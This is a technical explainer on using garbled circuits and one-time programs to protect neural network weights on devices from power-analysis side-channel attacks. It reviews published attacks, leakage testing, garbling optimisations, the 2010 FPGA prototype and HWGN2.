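# Garbled circuits and secure multi-party computation as a defence of neural networks against side-channel leakage

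## How neural networks leak and how garbled circuits work

A garbled circuit is an encrypted version of a logic circuit. A computer can run it once and get the right output without learning any of the values that pass through it. Andrew Yao invented the technique in the 1980s for secure two-party computation, in which two parties compute a result from their private data without showing it to each other. Most implementations run between powerful machines such as cloud servers. A smaller group of researchers has put garbled circuits into hardware to keep the holder of a chip from learning about the neural network that runs on it.

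A vendor trains a neural network and ships it in a device, such as a camera or a fitness tracker. The network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a non-linear activation function. Training sets the weights, and the vendor has paid for both these and the layout of the layers. The vendor can lock the chip's memory against direct reading, but whoever holds the device can feed it inputs as often as they like and put a probe next to it. The chip's power consumption, electromagnetic emissions and running time can all vary with the data it processes. Each of these by-products is called a side channel, and a recording of one side channel during one run is called a trace.

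### Recovering a weight from measurements

The standard way to recover weights from traces is correlation power analysis, which cryptographers first developed to extract encryption keys. It relies on small processors resetting their data bus to zeros before each instruction, which makes the power needed to put a value on the bus grow with the value's Hamming weight, the number of ones in its binary form.

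Suppose the chip multiplies an input x by a secret weight w. The attacker runs the device on many known inputs and records a trace for each. Then the attacker guesses a weight, computes the product that the chip would have produced for each input, and counts the ones. With inputs 3, 4, 5 and 7, a weight of 5 gives the products 15, 20, 25 and 35, which contain 4, 2, 3 and 3 ones. A weight of 4 gives 12, 16, 20 and 28, with 2, 1, 2 and 3 ones. The last step is to compare each list of predictions h with the measured power T at one moment in the traces, by means of the Pearson correlation coefficient:

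ρ = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(Tᵢ − T̄) / √( Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)² )

If the true weight is 5 and the measurements are free of noise, the guess 5 gives a correlation of 1 and the guess 4 gives only 0.5. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of traces before the right guess stands out. The attacker recovers one weight at a time, so the effort grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

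Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019), in *CSI NN*, used this method to reverse-engineer whole networks running on two microcontrollers, an 8-bit Atmel ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. They measured the signal with an electromagnetic probe over the chip and an oscilloscope, and opened the chip's package to get a cleaner signal. Their attacker did not know the network's architecture, could feed in random inputs and see the outputs, and did not disturb the computation. The networks had no protection against side channels.

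The weights on the 8-bit chip were 32-bit floating-point numbers, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. Trying all 2³² candidates takes a lot of computation, so Batina and colleagues at first assumed a weight between −5 and 5 with two decimal places, and attacked the product byte by byte with 1,000 traces. In one run, the method recovered a weight of 0.89 as 0.890625. A network still works with slightly wrong weights, whereas an encryption key has to be recovered exactly.

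Batina and colleagues could identify the activation function from how long it took to run. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU, which only replaces negative numbers with zero, took about 6 microseconds on average over 2,000 measurements, and softmax took about 814. Tanh and sigmoid had similar averages of 185 and 189 microseconds, but their fastest runs took 52 and 152. They could count the neurons by eye, because each neuron appears in the trace as a row of multiplications followed by an activation function. The boundaries between layers were harder to see. To find them, the researchers ran the weight attack on a neuron twice, assuming first that its inputs came from the previous layer and then that they came from the neurons just recovered, and kept the assumption that gave the higher correlation.

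Repeating this layer by layer produced a working copy of the network. On the Cortex-M3, a network with four hidden layers of 200 neurons each classified handwritten digits with 98.16% accuracy, and its copy reached 98.15%. A convolutional network for small colour photographs reached 78.47%, and its copy 78.11%. The convolutional network stored its numbers in 8-bit fixed-point form, and attacking it took more traces, between 10,000 and 50,000 depending on which intermediate value the attack used.

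*Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) lists later attacks by other groups on networks running on an Intel desktop processor, an Nvidia Jetson Nano and Google's Edge TPU. Attacks have also become more precise. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of a floating-point weight from an Arm Cortex-M4. They used a profiled attack, in which the attacker first practises on a device of the same type with weights the attacker chooses. From 50,000 practice traces they learned what the power use looks like for each Hamming weight of the product. To find the target's weight, they first tested 40,001 candidates between −2 and 2 using only the leading bits of the product, then searched more finely around the best six, and finally tested 22,550 exact 32-bit values. In 100 repetitions, the attack found the exact weight 99 times with 171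 traces and every time with 263.

This result is narrow. Fillo and colleagues attacked a single weight, 1.43, in the first layer, where the attacker chooses the input that the weight is multiplied by. The practice traces and the attack traces came from the same board, and the firmware did its floating-point arithmetic in software, although the chip has a hardware unit for it. Batina and colleagues had already copied whole networks at lower precision, and the copy matters more to a thief than the last bits of each weight.

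Chip designers can borrow countermeasures such as masking and shuffling from cryptography. Masking splits every secret value into random shares, while shuffling puts a neuron's multiplications in a new random order on each run. Shuffling adds little overhead, but the usual algorithm contains a division, and Ganesan and colleagues found that the division's power use reveals the order. An attacker can then sort the pieces of each trace back into place. Puškáč and colleagues kept a division but disguised the numbers in it with secret random factors, so an attacker who reads them still does not learn the order. A later step removes the disguise without division. The change increases running time by 4% for a layer of 100 neurons and 0.49% for one of 1,000. In their experiment, correlation power analysis on a small network then failed.

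### The leakage test

One failed attack says little about a chip, since the next attacker may have a better model or more patience. Evaluation laboratories therefore want a check that does not depend on any particular attack. The common choice is test vector leakage assessment, or TVLA, which came from the company Cryptography Research, now Rambus. The laboratory records one set of traces in which the device always processes the same fixed input, and another in which the inputs are random. At every point in time it compares the two sets with Welch's t-test:

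t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average measurements in the two sets, s₁² and s₂² are their variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of traces. If the data do not affect power use, the averages differ only by noise and t stays near zero. By convention, a t value beyond ±4.5 counts as detected leakage. Under the rules of *a testing methodology for side channel resistance validation* (2015), a device with such a value fails even if nobody has extracted a key.

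With large sets of traces, the score at any one point falls beyond 4.5 by chance about seven times in a million. But with traces of 24,400 points, as in Fillo and colleagues' recordings, chance alone could cause a false alarm in up to one test in six.

The opposite error, missing real leakage, matters more for a claim of protection. A score under 4.5 means only that the test did not detect leakage with the traces it had. Suppose the two averages differ by one hundredth of the noise's standard deviation. With 100,000 traces in each set, the expected score is about 2.2 and the device passes. With 405,000, the same device has an expected score of 4.5 and is on the edge of failing. The test also looks at one moment at a time and compares only averages, so it can miss leakage that shows only in the combination of several moments or in the spread of the measurements. Badly misaligned traces weaken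 it further. Bronchain, Schneider and Standaert, in *Multi-Tuple Leakage Detection and the Dependent Signal Issue*, point out that the test, like any statistical test, rests on assumptions about the samples.

The t-test used in TVLA is popular partly because it makes an evaluation less dependent on the device's architecture. It also meets laboratories' need for a fast and robust method, which Schneider and Moradi (2015) describe in *Leakage Assessment Methodology*. Standaert (2017), in *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, calls TVLA a qualitative tool and objects to using it as a pass-fail test for "safe" devices when nobody has defined what safe means. A reported t-score is of little use without the number of traces used to compute it.

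### Garbling one gate

Correlation power analysis requires the attacker to predict which value the chip will handle if the weight is w and the input is x. Garbling prevents this prediction because the chip no longer handles that value.

The first step is to write the network as a Boolean circuit, which consists of wires that carry single bits and gates that combine them. Two kinds of gate are enough here. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 if its inputs differ. The numbers in the network usually become integers first. In the two-layer network of *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025), the program multiplies all values by a factor such as 1,000 and stores them as whole numbers. In that implementation, as is usual, the owner of the network is the garbler, who encrypts the circuit, and the client with the input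 data is the evaluator, who runs it. For a device in a customer's hands, the vendor garbles the circuit and the chip evaluates it.

To multiply a binary weight by a binary input, a circuit first computes the AND of each weight bit with each input bit. For example, one gate computes c = a AND b from the vendor's weight bit a and the user's input bit b, both 1 here.

The garbler draws two random strings, called wire labels, for each wire, typically of 128 bits each. A₀ stands for a = 0 and A₁ for a = 1, and the other two wires get B₀, B₁ and C₀, C₁ in the same way. A label does not reveal which bit it stands for. One bit of each label serves as its select bit. The two labels of a wire have opposite select bits, and the garbler chooses at random which label gets the 0. In this example, A₁ and B₀ have select bit 0, and A₀ and B₁ have select bit 1.

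Next the garbler encrypts the gate's truth table. For each combination of input labels it computes

H(A ‖ B ‖ i) ⊕ C

where H is a hash function, ‖ joins strings end to end, i is the number of the gate and ⊕ is XOR, bit by bit. C is the output label that belongs to the combination. The hash produces a string that looks random to anyone who lacks either of the two input labels, so it hides C completely from them. The garbler then sorts the four rows by select bits.

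| Select bits of the input labels | Labels that open the row | Label inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | A₁ and B₀ | C₀ |
| 0, 1 | A₁ and B₁ | C₁ |
| 1, 0 | A₀ and B₀ | C₀ |
| 1, 1 | A₀ and B₁ | C₀ |

The evaluator receives only the encrypted rows in this order, and it also needs one label for each input wire. The garbler knows that the weight bit a is 1, so it sends A₁, which looks like a random string to the evaluator. The input bit is harder because the user does not want to tell the vendor that b = 1, and the vendor cannot simply send both labels. With A₁, B₀ and B₁, the evaluator could open two rows and see two different output labels. This would reveal that the weight bit is 1, since a weight bit of 0 would give the same label in both rows.

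Oblivious transfer solves this. In this protocol, a sender has two messages and a receiver has a choice bit. The receiver gets the chosen message and learns nothing about the other, and the sender does not learn which one the receiver chose. A simple version, for parties who follow the protocol, uses public-key encryption. The receiver sends two public keys but has the private key only for the one matching its choice. The sender encrypts the first message with the first key and the second message with the second key, then sends both. The receiver can decrypt only the message it chose, and the sender cannot tell which one that is because the two keys look alike. In the garbling protocol, the messages are B₀ and B₁ and the choice bit is b, so the evaluator receives B_b. The parties need one transfer for each of the evaluator's input bits and can run them all in parallel.

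The evaluator holds A₁ and B₁, whose select bits are 0 and 1, so it goes straight to the second row. It hashes the two labels together, XORs the result with the row and gets C₁, without learning that this label stands for 1. If the gate feeds another gate, C₁ serves as a key there, and the evaluation continues through the circuit. The garbler supplies a small table for decoding labels into bits only for the final outputs.

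Each garbled circuit can safely be used only once. If the evaluator ran the same circuit on a second input, it would collect both labels on some wires and could start to compare rows, as described above. The garbler therefore prepares a new circuit with new labels for every inference. This adds a lot of work, but it also blocks correlation power analysis, which needs many traces in which the same secret is combined with different known inputs. In each new circuit, a weight bit of 1 is represented by a different random 128-bit string, so the attacker can't use a guess about the weight to predict the bits on the data bus.

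### What a gate costs

Each encrypted row is as long as a label, 128 bits or 16 bytes. The gate above therefore takes up 64 bytes, as does an XOR gate in the plain scheme. Three improvements have reduced this size.

In 2008 Kolesnikov and Schneider, in *Improved Garbled Circuit*, made XOR gates free. In their scheme the garbler no longer draws both labels of a wire at random. It draws one secret string for the whole circuit, the free-XOR offset Δ, and sets the second label of every wire to the first one XOR Δ. So A₁ = A₀ ⊕ Δ and B₁ = B₀ ⊕ Δ. For an XOR gate the garbler defines C₀ = A₀ ⊕ B₀, and the evaluator simply XORs the two labels it holds:

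- A₀ ⊕ B₀ = C₀
- A₀ ⊕ B₁ = A₀ ⊕ B₀ ⊕ Δ = C₁
- A₁ ⊕ B₀ = A₀ ⊕ Δ ⊕ B₀ = C₁
- A₁ ⊕ B₁ = A₀ ⊕ Δ ⊕ B₀ ⊕ Δ = C₀

The results match the truth table of XOR, so the gate needs no encrypted rows or hashing. A NOT gate needs none either, since the garbler only has to swap the meaning of the two labels. However, Δ is a single point of failure, because anyone who learns both labels of one wire can compute it, and with it the second label of every wire the evaluator has visited. Kolesnikov and Schneider considered the effect on security very slight, because an attacker would first have to break the encryption of some gate. Levi and Hazay (2023) showed in *Garbled Circuits from an SCA Perspective* that measuring the garbler's power consumption can also reveal Δ.

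Row reduction, an earlier idea of Naor, Pinkas and Sumner, saves one row per gate. The garbler sets the output label equal to the hash that would encrypt the first row, instead of drawing it at random. A string XORed with itself is all zeros, so the first row is always zero and the garbler doesn't need to send it. The remaining three rows take 48 bytes. Row reduction works with free-XOR because the garbler fixes only one of the two output labels and gets the other by adding Δ. A later variant by Pinkas and colleagues reduces the table to two rows but fixes both output labels, so the garbler cannot make them differ by Δ. For some years, designers had to choose between free-XOR and two-row AND gates.

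Zahur, Rosulek and Evans (2015), in *Two Halves Make a Whole*, removed the conflict. They observed that an AND gate is cheaper if one of the parties already knows one of its inputs, and then split an ordinary AND gate into two gates of this kind. Let r be the select bit of B₀. It is random, and only the garbler knows it. The label that the evaluator holds for b has the select bit s = b ⊕ r, which the evaluator can see and which reveals nothing about b. Then

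a AND b = (a AND r) ⊕ (a AND s)

because the two terms with r cancel.

In the first half, a AND r, the garbler knows r. It prepares two rows, H(A₀) ⊕ G₀ and H(A₁) ⊕ G₀ ⊕ rΔ, where rΔ is Δ if r = 1 and zero otherwise. The evaluator opens one of them with its label for a. It gets G₀, the label for 0, unless a and r are both 1, in which case it gets G₀ ⊕ Δ, the label for 1. In the second half, a AND s, the evaluator knows s. The garbler again prepares two rows. The label of b with select bit 0 opens the first, which contains E₀, and the label with select bit 1 opens the second, which contains E₀ ⊕ A₀. If s = 0, the result has to be 0 and the evaluator takes E₀. If s = 1, it XORs the second row's content with its own label for a, which gives E₀ if a = 0 and E₀ ⊕ Δ if a = 1. Row reduction removes one row from each half. The evaluator then XORs the two results, which requires no further rows, so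 the whole gate takes two rows, or 32 bytes.

Counted in this way, with 16 bytes to a ciphertext, Zahur and colleagues' comparison of the schemes looks like this:

| Scheme | XOR gate | AND gate | Hashes the evaluator computes per AND gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rows, no select bits | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 4 |
| Four rows with select bits | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 1 |
| Row reduction to three | 48 bytes | 48 bytes | 1 |
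| Row reduction to two | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | 1 |
| Free-XOR with row reduction to three | 0 | 48 bytes | 1 |
| Half-gates | 0 | 32 bytes | 2 |

Half-gates require the second hash. In Zahur and colleagues' benchmarks, the saving in data outweighed this extra work, and half-gates took up to 25% less time and used up to 20% less energy overall. The result could be different on a small chip that computes hashes slowly.

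In a neural network, the example gate can be smaller still because the vendor knows the weight bit in advance, so a single 16-byte half-gate is enough. Multiplying an 8-bit weight by an 8-bit input takes 64 such gates, or 1,024 bytes, for the partial products alone. The AND gates that add the partial products, and those deeper in the network where neither party knows the values, need the full 32 bytes each.

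Zahur and colleagues also proved that two ciphertexts are the minimum for any scheme using the techniques known at the time. In 2021, Rosulek and Roy beat this bound in *Three Halves Make a Whole?* by splitting the labels in half and treating the halves separately. Their AND gate takes one and a half labels plus five bits, or just under 25 bytes, and XOR stays free. Half-gates remain the common choice, however. In *Reading It like an Open Book*, Shen and Jin examined seven open-source frameworks as of May 2024. All of them used free-XOR, four used half-gates and one had adopted the newer scheme. All seven built H from the encryption standard AES, for which many processors have dedicated instructions. Acharya, Azari and colleagues, in *Securely Instantiating ‘Half Gates’ Garbling in the Standard Model*, count half-gates among the most efficient schemes.

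### Hiding the network's structure

The circuit described so far is public. The evaluator sees how the gates are connected, and only the values on the wires are secret. In this setting, called secure function evaluation, both parties know the function and hide their inputs. For a neural network, this protects the weights if the vendor treats them as inputs, but not the number of layers and neurons or the activation functions. Batina and colleagues recover these from timing and the shape of the trace, but a public circuit reveals them without any measurement.

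Private function evaluation hides the function too. Kolesnikov and Schneider define it as evaluation in which only one party knows the function and the other learns nothing about it beyond its size and the numbers of inputs and outputs. It is usually done with a universal circuit, which can imitate any other circuit up to a certain size. The universal circuit takes a description of the circuit to imitate as an additional input, much as a processor takes a program. The parties garble the universal circuit, which is public, and the vendor's description of the network is another secret input.

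A universal circuit contains many small switches that route values. Each switch takes two bits x and y and a secret control bit p, and swaps x and y if p = 1. It computes f = p AND (x ⊕ y) and outputs x ⊕ f and y ⊕ f. This takes one AND gate and three XOR gates, so free-XOR helps a great deal. Kolesnikov and Schneider put the saving for universal circuits at a factor of up to four. A universal circuit is still much larger than the circuit it imitates. It reveals an upper limit on that circuit's size, which the vendor can pad.

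### What the security proof covers

In cryptography, an honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees, while a malicious party may depart from the protocol. A malicious garbler could garble a different circuit that outputs the user's private data, and the evaluator would not notice because encrypted gates all look alike. The classic remedy is cut-and-choose, in which the garbler prepares many garbled copies, and the evaluator has a random selection opened, checks them, and runs the rest only if those are correct. This multiplies the computation and communication required. Kolesnikov and Schneider's proof, like much of the work on garbled hardware, covers honest-but-curious parties.

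The proof also partly covers an attacker who holds a probe to the chip, although this attacker does not fit neatly into the scheme because the probe picks up things that are not messages. Kolesnikov and Schneider describe a simulator that receives only the evaluator's own input and the final output. From these it builds a fake garbled circuit that always produces that output, and no efficient method can distinguish the fake from a real one. The simulator never had the weights, so the fake cannot contain them. A power trace of the evaluator's chip depends on the data the chip handles, which are the encrypted rows, one label per wire and the user's own input. The proof already allows a curious evaluator to see all of this data, so a trace of a real run reveals no more about the weights than a trace of a fake run would.

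Levi and Hazay call it folklore in the field that the evaluator is relatively safe from side-channel attacks, and say their own results support it. The argument holds only if the chip runs each garbled circuit once and never holds both labels of a wire. The garbler must also be out of the attacker's reach, because it holds the weights, both labels of every wire and Δ. If it sits on the probed chip, the proof offers no protection. Even when these conditions are met, the output is not secret, so a customer can still query the device many times and train an imitation on the answers. The user's input is also exposed to a third person with a probe, because the chip handles it in the clear before the oblivious transfer.

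## The first garbled hardware against leakage: one-time programs on an FPGA, 2010

Most side-channel countermeasures try to limit what a chip leaks. With a garbled circuit, the evaluator's chip can leak all the data it handles, because an attacker who read its whole memory would still not find the weights. A trace is a function of that data plus noise, so an attacker who had the data could simulate an equally good trace and would learn nothing more from a real one.

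Around 2010, most research on leakage-resilient cryptography assumed a limit on the number of bits that leak, and the designer had to argue that a real chip stays below it. Garbling needs no such limit, and its protection doesn't depend on the kind of side channel.

### One-time programs

In the ordinary protocol, the evaluator gets the labels for its input bits from the garbler by oblivious transfer, but a device that works offline cannot reach a garbler. In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum replaced the transfer with a small piece of hardware. A one-time program computes a function on a single input of the user's choice and reveals nothing about the function beyond that result. Software alone cannot enforce the limit of one input, since a user can copy it and run the copy on a second input.

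The hardware is a one-time memory, and the program needs one for each input bit. The memory stores the two labels of the input wire and a marker bit set to 0. When the user requests the label for 0 or for 1, the memory checks that the marker is still 0, sets it to 1 and outputs the label. After that, it returns an error for every request. It never accesses the other label, even to erase it, because accessing it could leak it.

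Goldwasser and colleagues assume that this hardware does not leak memory cells it never accesses, and that nobody can reset the marker bit. The attacker may learn the marker bit and the contents of every cell the device accesses. These assumptions are much weaker than those of an older proposal, in which a fully shielded processor decrypts and runs the program one instruction at a time. That processor uses its secret key at every step, so a leak at any step can expose the whole program. The total work of the one-time memories depends only on the lengths of the input and the labels, not on how long the program runs.

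Offline use, however, leaves a gap in the proof. The user has the whole garbled circuit before choosing an input, and can open some of the memories and run part of the circuit before choosing the remaining bits. The simulator in the proof has to build a fake circuit with the right output, but that output is not fixed until the user has chosen the whole input. Goldwasser and colleagues solved this by having each memory also release a random bit, whichever label the user requests, and XORing the circuit's output bit with all of these random bits. Until the user has opened every memory, they cannot tell whether the output is flipped. The simulator can therefore wait for the last request, look up the true output and set the last random bit to match. Bellare, Hoang and Rogaway later gave a general definition of garbling that stays secure when the user chooses inputs in this adaptive way.

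The drawback is that the garbled circuit's size grows roughly in proportion to the original program's longest possible running time, while a program for the shielded processor stays about as small as the original.

One-time memories have also remained a proposal. In the blog post *One-Time Programs* (2022), the cryptographer Matthew Green says the missing hardware is the likely reason nobody uses one-time programs, and describes an attempt to build them from hardware already in phones and cloud services. *One Time Programs with Limited Memory*, by Durnoga, Dziembowski and colleagues (2015), does without the special memory but has to assume a limit on the device's memory and a limit on its total leakage, the second of which garbling had made unnecessary.

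### The FPGA implementation

Järvinen, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2010), in *Garbled Circuits for Leakage-Resilience*, built what they believed to be the first hardware that evaluates garbled circuits. They garbled the encryption standard AES. The sender's secret is the AES key, which corresponds to the weights of a neural network. The user supplies a 16-byte message and gets it back encrypted.

Their design has three stages:

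- **Encoding** turns the bits of the message into labels. It has to run in trusted hardware, because this stage handles both the plain message and the choice between two labels. One-time memories could do it, perhaps on a USB token, as could an extended version of the security chip found in many PCs. For larger functions, Järvinen and colleagues prefer a tamper-proof smartcard with a counter that allows one request per input bit.
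- **Evaluation** runs the garbled circuit. It needs no protection, and the attacker may even interfere with it.
- **Decoding** turns the output labels into bits. The attacker may watch this stage but must not be able to change it. It rejects any label that is not one of the two valid ones for its wire, so an attacker who tampers with the evaluation cannot get a false result accepted.

*Revisiting Garbled Circuits* (2010), a blog report on the conference talk, adds that the trusted part could be the user's own computer, while rented hardware runs the computationally heavy middle stage.

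Järvinen and colleagues also changed how the output is withheld. In the 2008 scheme, each one-time memory stores one random bit for every output bit. In their scheme, each memory stores a single random string as long as the security parameter, and the user needs the XOR of all these strings to decode any output. AES has 128 output bits and their strings have 127, so the change saves one bit per memory. It saves more for functions with longer outputs, but a network that classifies images into ten digits needs only four output bits, so the 2008 scheme would store fewer bits per memory.

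Järvinen and colleagues' prototype implements only the evaluation stage. It runs at 50 MHz on an Altera Cyclone II, a low-cost FPGA, and a host computer writes the garbled circuit and the input labels into the board's memory. The evaluator works like a small processor with 18 instructions and three registers, each of which holds one label. One group of instructions XORs two labels, which is enough to evaluate an XOR gate under free-XOR. Another group evaluates the remaining gates by using the select bits to find the right row, hashing the input labels with SHA-256 and decrypting the row. In one version of the prototype, a general-purpose processor runs these steps and calls a separate hash unit. The other version is a stand-alone circuit with its own control logic.

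The team started from an AES circuit with 11,286 gates that were not free. They replaced 4,086 of these, the XNOR gates, which output the opposite of XOR, with free XOR gates and moved the inversion into the gates that follow. This left 7,200 gates with three rows of 16 bytes each and 40 one-input gates with a single row, or 346,240 bytes in total. Half-gates, which came five years later, would reduce this to about 230,000 bytes. By keeping labels in the registers and trying different orders of evaluation, the team also cut the memory needed for intermediate labels from 533 to 271 kilobytes.

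The prototypes compare with an unprotected AES circuit on the same FPGA as follows:

| | Processor with hash unit | Stand-alone unit | Unprotected AES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic cells | 7,501 | 6,252 | 2,418 |
| Flip-flops | 4,364 | 3,274 | 431 |
| Memory blocks of 4,096 bits | 22 | 8 | 0 |
| Clock frequency | 50 MHz | 50 MHz | 66 MHz |
| Clock cycles per message block | 62,629,261 | 7,201,150 | 10 |
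| Time per message block | 1.25 s | 144 ms | 0.15 µs |

Measured in logic cells, each containing one LUT and one flip-flop, the stand-alone unit is 2.6 times as large as the unprotected circuit. This is within the range of 1.5 to 5 that Järvinen and colleagues quote for countermeasures against power analysis. The unit stays the same size whatever function it evaluates, because the garbled circuit is stored as data in external memory.

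Järvinen and colleagues call their implementation provably leakage-free, but their measurements cover area and speed only. For leakage they rely on the proof.

### Where the factor of a million comes from

Later papers put the overhead of this design at about 10⁶. *HWGN2* (Hashemi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this figure may be why others did not pursue garbling as a defence against side channels. The original figure is 950,000, which is the stand-alone unit's 144 milliseconds divided by the unprotected AES circuit's 0.1515 microseconds. The AES time assumes that circuit's maximum frequency of 66 MHz, while the prototype ran at 50 MHz, so the factor is lower when counted in clock cycles, at about 720,000. The version with the general-purpose processor is more than eight million times slower than unprotected AES.

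The garbled version's 144 milliseconds do not include moving data to and from the board. They also exclude garbling, which was not measured because the prototype does not do it. On the other hand, the baseline is very fast. Its AES circuit works on many bits at once and finishes in 10 cycles, while the garbled evaluator processes one gate at a time and spends 84.3% of its time reading and writing external memory. Hashing takes under 10 of the 144 milliseconds, so faster memory access would have helped far more than a faster hash unit. An AES chip with one protection against power analysis was 3.88 times slower than an unprotected one. With the same slowdown, the baseline would still be about 245,000 times faster than the garbled version.

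Järvinen and colleagues also report that their hardware was 10 to 17 times faster than garbled AES in software, which took about 2 seconds on a 3 GHz desktop processor. But the hardware ran an optimised circuit, while the software ran the original. On the original circuit, the stand-alone unit took 225 milliseconds, about 7 to 11 times faster than the software.

For a neural network, the time per gate is more useful than the ratio to AES. Dividing 144 milliseconds by 7,240 gates gives about 20 microseconds per non-free gate, including the time spent on XOR gates. An 8-bit multiplication needs 64 AND gates for the partial products and more to add them, so it would take at least a millisecond. A layer with 40,000 weights, the number between two of the 200-neuron layers that Batina and colleagues copied, would take roughly a minute.

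Circuits can protect against some side channels without garbling, and with much less overhead. *RiCaSi* (Mantel, Scheidel and colleagues, 2020) converts ordinary C programs into plain Boolean circuits that run in software, to prevent leakage through the cache, a small fast memory shared by programs on the same processor. Many AES programs look up values in tables at positions that depend on the key, and another program can find out from the cache which positions they used. A circuit has no such lookups and accesses the same addresses on every run. For the AES code in the OpenSSL library, the upper bound on leakage fell from 73.82 bits to zero for an attacker who can see which memory entries are in the cache afterwards. It also fell to zero for three other types of attacker, including one who measures the running time. The converted programs ran about a hundred to a thousand times slower than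 the originals.

Mantel and colleagues compare their factor of 10³ with the garbled hardware's 10⁶, but the baselines differ, since theirs is ordinary AES software. The protection also differs, because the wires in their circuits carry real bits and someone with a probe on the chip can still try correlation power analysis.

### Why a garbled circuit works only once

This example uses the AND gate from the previous section, where a is the vendor's hidden weight bit and b is the user's input bit. In it, the vendor lets the device use the same garbled gate twice. Labels are four characters long to keep the example short.

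In the first run the user sets b to 0, and the gate's output label is 3A7F. In the second run the user sets b to 1. There are two possibilities:

| Hidden weight bit | Output label for input 0 | Output label for input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3A7F | 3A7F |
| 1 | 3A7F | D21C |

The weight bit is 0 if the labels are identical and 1 if they differ, so the user can determine the bit without knowing what 3A7F stands for.

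A multiplier combines each input bit with all eight bits of an 8-bit weight, so switching a single input bit from 0 to 1 reveals the complete weight. If the weight is 5, or 00000101 in binary, two of the eight output labels change. A user can extend this attack to every weight in the first layer by running the circuit twice, once with all input bits at 0 and once with all at 1.

Free-XOR makes reuse even worse, because the two labels for b reveal the offset Δ and therefore the second label of every wire. The user can then try all four combinations of input labels at any AND gate. Three of them give the same output label, and the fourth, which gives a different one, must be 1 AND 1. The user thus learns which label stands for 0 and which for 1 on both input wires, in every layer of the network.

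An attacker who cannot read the labels directly could do much of this with a probe. They would record many runs with b = 0 and many with b = 1, average each set, and compare the averages at the moment the chip stores the gate's output. The averages agree if the weight bit is 0, because the chip stores the same string in both sets, and almost always differ if it is 1.

Keeping a copy of a used circuit is harmless in itself, because running it again with the same input labels gives the same output labels. The danger is that the evaluator obtains the second label for an input bit. A one-time memory therefore releases only one label per bit, and a garbler must never answer two oblivious transfers for the same wire.

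Every inference therefore needs a freshly garbled circuit, and only someone who holds the weights can prepare it, since the garbler has to choose the label for each weight bit. The vendor can garble circuits in advance and ship a stock of them with the device, which needs a new delivery when they run out. A gigabyte would hold about 2,900 garbled copies of the 2010 AES circuit, and each copy would need 128 one-time memories for the message.

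Järvinen and colleagues suggest avoiding the deliveries by having the smartcard that encodes the input also garble the circuits. This would put the secrets back on a device the customer holds. The card would hold both labels of every wire and process them for every gate in the network, whereas a one-time memory only has to keep one unused label from leaking. The design would then depend on the card being tamper-proof, and Levi and Hazay have since attacked a garbler through its power use. Hashemi and colleagues put only the evaluator on their chip, and the vendor garbles the network offline.

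## HWGN2: a garbled processor that hides a neural network

The 2010 prototype had to hide only an AES key, because the AES algorithm is public. A vendor of neural networks wants to hide the weights and also the layout of the layers, since knowing the layout helps an attacker recover the weights. Hashemi and colleagues, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Florida, designed HWGN2, short for hardware garbled neural network, to hide both. They published a preprint in August 2022 and a shorter conference version later that year. The design is the same in both, but the reported test conditions differ.

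HWGN2 uses a processor as the universal circuit. The vendor turns the network into a program for a MIPS processor, which has few kinds of instruction, and garbles the program. An FPGA in the user's device then runs it. To ship another network, the vendor only needs another program, whereas a masked accelerator needs a new circuit. An earlier system, GarbledCPU, also evaluated a garbled MIPS processor on an FPGA. Hashemi and colleagues made the hardware much smaller and tested it for leakage.

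### The threat model

The attacker is an honest-but-curious user who chooses the inputs and records power and electromagnetic traces, with a probe or remotely. The attack succeeds if it reveals the weights or the layout.

Levi and Hazay's attack on free-XOR measures the garbler, which is not on the HWGN2 chip. This is a better reason to consider HWGN2 safe from the attack than the one Hashemi and colleagues give, which is that HWGN2 keeps the function private. HWGN2's garbling software does use free-XOR, and hiding the program would not protect the offset Δ from an attacker who could place a probe next to the garbler.

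The preprint, unlike the conference version, also covers a malicious vendor, using cut-and-choose with more than 40 garbled copies. The user picks 40 at random, runs them on the same input and compares the outputs, then runs the remaining copies and takes the majority result. As Hashemi and colleagues describe it, this check only detects copies that disagree, so a vendor who corrupts all of them in the same way would pass.

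### From network to garbled program

The vendor first writes the network as a netlist, which is a list of gates and the connections between them. In the conference version, Hashemi and colleagues use one 8-bit operation code per gate. A MIPS instruction has 32 bits, so they pack four gates into one modified instruction. Their largest test network has 9,380 gates, which makes 2,345 instructions.

That network has three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each and about 2.9 million weights, so 9,380 gates cannot include a separate multiplier for each weight. The netlist presumably describes a smaller circuit that the device reuses. Hashemi and colleagues do not explain how this repetition fits into 2,345 instructions.

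The vendor garbles both the instructions and the mapping, a table the device uses to convert each garbled instruction into operations. The mapping covers the full MIPS instruction set, although a neural network needs only part of it. A shorter table would save work but would help the user guess which instructions the program contains. For example, a table without multiplication would suggest a network with binary weights, which can replace multiplication with XNOR gates and a count of the ones.

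### One inference, step by step

HWGN2 has two modes. In the first, the device receives one instruction at a time:

1. The vendor draws the wire labels and garbles the program. None of this depends on the user's input, so the vendor can do it in advance.
2. The user gets the labels for their input bits by oblivious transfer.
3. The vendor sends one garbled instruction, with the tables and labels for its gates.
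4. The device looks the instruction up in the mapping, converts it into operations and sends these to its arithmetic unit. It then overwrites the instruction memory with zeros.
5. The device sends the resulting output labels to the vendor, and the vendor sends the next instruction.
6. At the end, the vendor sends the tables for the gates connected to the network's output, followed by the labels for decoding. The user decodes the result.

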